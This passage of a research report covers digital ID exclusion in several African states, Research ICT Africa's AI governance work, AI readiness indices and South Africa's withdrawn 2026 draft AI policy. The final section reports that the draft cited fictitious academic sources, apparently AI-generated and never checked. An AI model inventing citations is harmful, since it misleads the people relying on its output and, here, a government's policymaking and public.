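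Digital ID starts to exclude people when other organisations require it. Sesan and Roberts report that Malawi's compulsory ID, which has few alternatives, has already excluded some people from mobile services and public programmes. In Senegal, people need a biometric card to get a phone number, a bank account, electricity or water. Roberts estimates that about 10 million people, just over 90% of those aged 15 and over, have a card, which leaves more than a million without one. He assumes that none of them has access to these services, though some may use a relative's account.

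Coverage figures also miss people whose records are wrong. Biometric Update's *Ugandan ID system a national security weapon that denies human rights* covers research in which sources said that errors kept 50,000 Ugandans over 80 from collecting their old-age grants. That would be about a quarter of the estimated 197,000 Ugandans of that age. The number is second-hand, but even half as many would be a serious failure. The ID system also did not always bring the promised efficiency. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University found that health workers still copied patients' ID details into paper booklets and that many remote areas had no fingerprint scanners.

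Registering people quickly can therefore reduce exclusion, but requiring the ID before everyone can get and use one deepens it. Malik's account supports this distinction, since he often had to ask banks and phone companies to delay ID requirements until enough Malawians had registered. A government could register people on his timetable and still accept other documents for years afterwards.

### Whether safeguards can wait

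The Institute of Development Studies' *The problem with digital IDs* takes the strictest position, arguing that governments should consider biometric IDs only after they have explained why they want them, assessed the effects on people who cannot use them, and put legal protections in place. Van der Spuy's published recommendations are less absolute, and many are addressed to governments whose systems were already running.

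Botswana is the best evidence that a state can add protection later. Its registration law dates from 1986, and its 2024 Data Protection Act requires impact assessments. But between the two laws, the national ID became necessary for SIM cards and voter checks without adequate oversight. Namibia had waited a decade for a data protection law and still had none when Sesan and Roberts published. Malawi eventually passed one, but enforcement was only beginning in 2025, eight years after mass registration.

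Delaying safeguards also creates interests that make reform harder. Malik won over Malawi's registration bureau partly by showing that it could earn money from identity checks. An agency that depends on such fees has a reason to resist limits on who may use its database.

A regulator can improve its procedures after a digital ID system launches, but it can't recall leaked fingerprints or make up for months someone spent without medical care. The case for acting before launch is therefore strongest for the risk assessment, legal limits on sharing data, an alternative for people who cannot use the ID, and a place to complain. These would take some time, but much less than the full list of recommendations from 2021.

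### Whether states can control their vendors

A state has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. In some agreements in the 2021 study, governments seemed to trade access to national ID databases for technology or infrastructure, and they may find it hard to withdraw that access later. Because so few contracts are public, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a state could change supplier or get its data back.

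Malawi did better on equipment and skills. The government kept the 2,000 registration kits, and the project trained 4,200 young Malawians to operate them, some of whom later worked on voter registration and the census. The project still depended heavily on foreign money. The government had agreed to pay half the cost, but by early 2017 its share had fallen to about a third.

Donors, like suppliers, can weaken public control. Sesan and Roberts put the cost of installing digital ID systems across Africa at $1 billion or more, and they found that foreign funders often press governments to adopt biometrics. Senegal rolled out its system without a formal risk assessment, and a World Bank-commissioned report on the system remains unpublished. The Bank could release that report without new legislation from any African parliament.

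## What this work implies for AI strategy and readiness

Van der Spuy's listed publications include nothing on AI strategy, so the implications of her research for AI are partly inferred. Her colleagues at RIA, who have worked on AI since 2020, argue that a country's AI policy depends on how well it governs data, what infrastructure it has and how many of its people can use digital services. Other organisations publish AI readiness indices that score every state on the same indicators. RIA's approach and these indices can lead to very different judgments of the same country.

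### How identity data and AI are connected

Between January 2020 and June 2021, Research ICT Africa (RIA) ran a project on AI in Africa for the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public funder. The researchers looked for AI initiatives across the continent and then examined a few in detail. RIA's *AI in Africa Policy (AI4D)* describes the project's aim as promoting data justice as well as compliance with privacy law. Data justice broadly means fairness in how data represent people and in who benefits from them.

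Razzano alone wrote the project's paper on digital identity, which examines two private services. The Ghanaian one, BACE-API, is facial recognition software trained to identify African faces, and one of its stated purposes was to reduce financial exclusion. Razzano doubted that it could, because it didn't address the underlying causes of exclusion. More accurate matching doesn't help someone who has no money to deposit. Private firms also disclosed so little that specific harms were very hard to identify.

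The South African service, GovChat, lets citizens communicate with government. One version collected national identity numbers, but no biometric data, to help process social relief grants. Razzano wrote that GovChat was "apparently" enhanced by natural language processing (software that interprets ordinary text), so it was not entirely clear how much AI the service used. Razzano took GovChat's competition dispute with WhatsApp as a sign that national competition law could become a check on global technology companies.

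The two cases show different connections between identity and AI. In Ghana the software identifies people, whereas in South Africa an automated service uses an identity number to determine whose application it is handling. A mistake in either could leave someone without a bank account or a grant. Razzano argued that AI worsens risks that identity systems already carry, including surveillance and exclusion through biased or unreliable software. It also adds the risk that officials improperly hand over their decisions to a machine. These risks are greater where people have few ways to seek redress, which van der Spuy and her co-authors found to be the case in most of the ten countries they studied.

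However, both services were only loosely connected to national identity registers, and Razzano acknowledged that AI use in digital identity might not yet be very advanced. The paper is better evidence of how AI could come to use national registers than of harm AI had already done. Its most practical recommendation is to assess social and economic risks before and after launch, using an assessment suited to the type of AI and data involved. A face-matching system and a chatbot fail in different ways, so a general checklist would probably miss some problems.

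### What RIA's researchers think AI policy depends on

RIA made a broader argument in its submission to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation. Its central claim is that inequality grows as more people get connected, because some can put the technology to full use while others can afford only a few basic services. RIA calls this the digital inequality paradox. The submission's chapter on AI includes parts on data governance, biometric identification and labour. Fifteen people prepared the submission, including Alison Gillwald and Araba Sey but not van der Spuy.

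AI is thought to worsen the disadvantage of people who are rarely online, because they leave little data behind and systems built on that data represent them badly. A bank or government that uses such a system to make decisions is more likely to treat them unfairly. Better design can remove some of the bias, but it can't supply data about people who have never been connected. RIA's household surveys provide good evidence of the gap in internet use. The claim that missing data leads to unfair decisions is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

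Data law mostly protects "negative" rights, such as freedom from surveillance. Research ICT Africa's *Taking digital inequality seriously for digital public infrastructure and data governance* concludes from the 2022 surveys that the main difficulties with shared digital systems have more to do with "positive" rights, such as access and the power to benefit. This complicates van der Spuy's earlier work. Most of the questions in the 2021 identity study concerned limits on the state, so an AI readiness test based on them alone would miss much of what RIA now considers most important.

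RIA's work on regulators reached governments through the AU Data Policy Framework. The African Union Commission commissioned RIA in 2021 to support the task team drafting it, according to RIA's *African Union Data Policy Framework*. The German development agency GIZ paid for this support through DataCipation, a programme van der Spuy now advises. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2022, according to the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022).

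The framework's guidance on personal data is fairly conventional. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Data Policy Framework* lists informed consent, collecting only necessary data, building privacy into the design of systems and giving data protection authorities the power to enforce the rules. An AI system that uses personal data would need the same safeguards. But the framework is not legally binding, as CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief* points out, so a government can endorse it and still leave its own regulator without staff. Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026) describes Africa's challenge as implementing and enforcing policy as well as writing it.

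RIA's main current work on AI is the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, which it announced in October 2025 in *Grounding AI governance in justice*. In *Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, Chetty and Sey set out nine lines of inquiry, on subjects ranging from structural inequality and data justice to democratic governance and the environment. They want policymakers to ask whether an AI system is just in its African setting, instead of copying rules written for rich countries. When they published the framework, they had not yet tested it with governments and civil society. RIA set up a lab that October to do so, partly by analysing national AI strategies. RIA's *New conference proceedings* introduces eighteen papers that apply the framework to subjects including biometrics and AI strategy.

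The proposals have become more ambitious since then. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026), an article on that year's Just AI conference, calls for:

- **Administrative law:** States should treat an algorithm's decision about welfare, policing or credit as "administrative action", so that it must be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair.
- **Oversight:** Citizen-led councils should have legal power to suspend harmful systems and order their redesign. Impact assessments should be mandatory and draw on local knowledge.
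- **Infrastructure:** African regions should build shared centres that rent out GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, so that they depend less on foreign cloud companies.

The first proposal is probably the easiest to adopt, since it relies on existing legal standards. It is also the closest to van der Spuy's own writing. She, Fuller and Gillwald counted administrative justice among South Africa's existing strengths in their Daily Maverick article on digital ID, though they were not discussing AI. The proposal would work well when a state agency refuses a grant. It is harder to apply to credit, because most lenders are private companies and administrative law mainly binds the state.

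If one of the citizen councils suspended a flawed system that pays grants, the people the council was protecting could go without money until the system was repaired. The council would need a manual alternative, much like the offline option that van der Spuy and her co-authors recommended for identity systems. The article gives no costs for the regional computing centres, which are likely to be by far the most expensive item.

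RIA's writing is less specific about skills. The Global Digital Compact submission stresses users' needs, including media literacy and fluency in the dominant languages of the internet, and the 2026 article calls for more support for women in AI, from early education to senior policymaking. Neither estimates how many engineers or trained regulators a country would need to oversee an AI system.

Van der Spuy's own research offers a more concrete starting point on laws and oversight. A government that plans to use AI in public services could ask most of the 2021 questions with little change, including whether a law authorises the system and whether the state assessed the risks of exclusion beforehand.

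### What readiness indices measure

The best-known index for comparing governments' AI readiness across many countries is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2022 edition combined 39 indicators into three "pillars", covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* because it covered 52 of the African Union's 55 member states, far more than rivals such as Stanford University's AI Index, which covered 16.

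The table shows how the 2022 edition scored the four countries that Diallo and colleagues studied.

| Country | Overall score | World rank | Government | Technology | Data and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 53.38 | 57 | 68.65 | 31.16 | 60.34 |
| Egypt | 49.42 | 65 | 63.46 | 36.07 | 48.72 |
| Kenya | 40.36 | 90 | 40.36 | 28.76 | 51.95 |
| Angola | 24.77 | 163 | 21.33 | 14.98 | 37.99 |

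Each overall score is the simple average of the three pillar scores, so a country can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. Mauritius, for example, ranked first in Africa despite a technology score of only 31. RIA's researchers treat data governance more like a precondition, so good infrastructure could not compensate for a regulator that doesn't work.

Diallo and colleagues criticise the indices mainly for their data. The Oxford indicator for open data came from a survey that covered only 23 African states, and countries without data received a zero, which lowered their scores as much as a real failure would. An indicator of engineering education relied on a world university ranking that, by their account, included African universities only from South Africa and Egypt. The indices also omitted published government policies. Stanford's 2021 report listed Kenya and Tunisia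 as the only African countries with AI strategies, although Mauritius and Egypt already had them, and Stanford did not correct this until 2023.

Some of the missing data may reflect real gaps, and a state that publishes no open data deserves a low score for it. But Diallo and colleagues accept that they often could not tell whether a source had left a country out or had found nothing to record there. The fair solution would be to mark unknown values as unknown and show how much the ranking depends on them.

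The authors propose closer study of each country's laws, strategies and economic circumstances. They argue that indices hide African states' progress. In Kenya, for example, they think the government deserved more credit than its score suggested, because it had put considerable money and political effort into creating good conditions for AI. But Mauritius is a counterexample to their argument, and shows that the index can also overrate a country. Its high score concealed weaknesses that they found in its data regulation, even though it had a data protection act and an independent commissioner.

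Kenya is also where Diallo and colleagues would differ most from a reader of the 2021 identity study. They credit the Kenyan government with preparing the ground for AI, but the same government admitted in court that it had launched a national digital ID without assessing the risks. Both judgments can be right, because a state can be good at promoting a technology and bad at protecting people from it. Diallo and colleagues themselves say that robust oversight is difficult for Kenya. Which judgment matters more depends on whether "ready" means ready to use AI or ready to govern it.

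An index should be able to keep common indicators and still measure protection. The Global Index on Responsible AI is an attempt to do this, comparing countries on human rights using more than 100,000 data points. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) announced a second edition of the index for July 2026. Such an index could cover many more countries than RIA's case studies, but it would still need evidence that the laws it counts are enforced.

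### National AI strategies in 2026

Most African countries have no national AI strategy, but the number that do has grown quickly. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 that had adopted one by April 2026, 13 of them in 2023 or later. The list is slightly inconsistent, with Zimbabwe appearing twice, dated 2023 and 2026, and Lesotho appearing both as a country with a strategy and as one still writing it. The African Union adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024 and planned to carry it out between 2025 and 2030.

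Of the ten countries in the 2021 identity study, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Zimbabwe have AI strategies on the OECD's list. South Africa and Uganda were still developing theirs, Lesotho's status is unclear, and Mozambique and Tanzania are not on it. Nigeria, Rwanda and Zimbabwe had no effective data protection law at the time of the study, but each passed one before the date the OECD gives for its AI strategy. RIA's work would suggest that order, though the dates don't show whether anyone enforces the laws.

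The OECD's account of what happens after countries adopt AI strategies draws on a workshop held in Nairobi in March 2026 with government representatives and experts from 12 African countries. They reported limited access to computing power and affordable internet, skilled people leaving for jobs abroad, uneven enforcement of data protection law, and falling development aid. Many countries already have regulators with relevant powers, but few have the technical capacity to assess risks specific to AI. A workshop can't measure how serious each problem is, but the list closely matches RIA's, and the participants included the officials who have to carry out the strategies.

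Where capacity is limited, the OECD suggests enforcing existing data, consumer protection and cybersecurity laws before creating new institutions, whereas RIA's 2026 article recommends new statutory councils. The OECD's advice is more realistic for a government with few specialists, because new councils would spread them across more bodies. But several of the agencies in the 2021 study regulated databases they ran themselves, and more money would not make them independent.

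Infrastructure can also advance well ahead of safeguards. The OECD cites Senegal's national data centre and its supercomputer for scientific research, which would presumably raise the country's score on a readiness index. But Senegal rolled out its biometric ID system without a formal risk assessment.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft policy

South Africa's attempt to write an AI policy went wrong in a way that none of these methods was designed to detect. The government had first released a policy framework. The OECD dates the framework to 2024, while *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, by RIA's Timcke, Schroeder and Haller, dates its release to the third quarter of 2025. The three researchers wrote that the framework needed clearer plans for implementation and for fitting in with other policies.

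A full draft policy followed on 10 April 2026, with two months for public comment. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the draft proposed an insurance fund and several new watchdogs, including an AI commission. The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the academic sources cited in the draft did not exist. According to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious.

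The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the "most plausible explanation" was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly checked, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news service. He accepted that this was more than a technical slip and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. A government notice dated 12 June formally withdrew the draft (ITWeb, 2026).

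An index that counts published strategies would have raised South Africa's score in April for a document that was partly invented, then lowered it two weeks later, although the country's computing power, skills and data protection law had not changed. Diallo and colleagues' method would handle this better because it also covers the laws and institutions around a strategy, which in South Africa still included the data protection act and the Information Regulator. But a researcher who read the draft for its policy content could also easily have missed the fake references, since the only way to find them is to look them up.

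RIA's researchers would see the episode mainly as evidence about state capacity. The department that was supposed to design AI oversight had not supervised its own use of AI, and the draft had passed through cabinet without anyone noticing the problem. This supports Razzano's earlier doubts about whether South African public bodies could comply with data protection law. It doesn't show that the proposed watchdogs were a bad idea. Press scrutiny also worked quickly, and a minister took public responsibility, which is better than the "organised irresponsibility" that van der Spuy describes in her thesis.

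The rewriting has been slow and less open. Schutters (2026) reported in September, in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that Malatsi had promised a new draft by March 2027. In November, officials working on it told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The parliamentary committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act. The redraft is due before cabinet by March, months later than the government first promised. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that public comment will open only after that. Cabinet will therefore consider the new text before the public has a formal chance to check its references.
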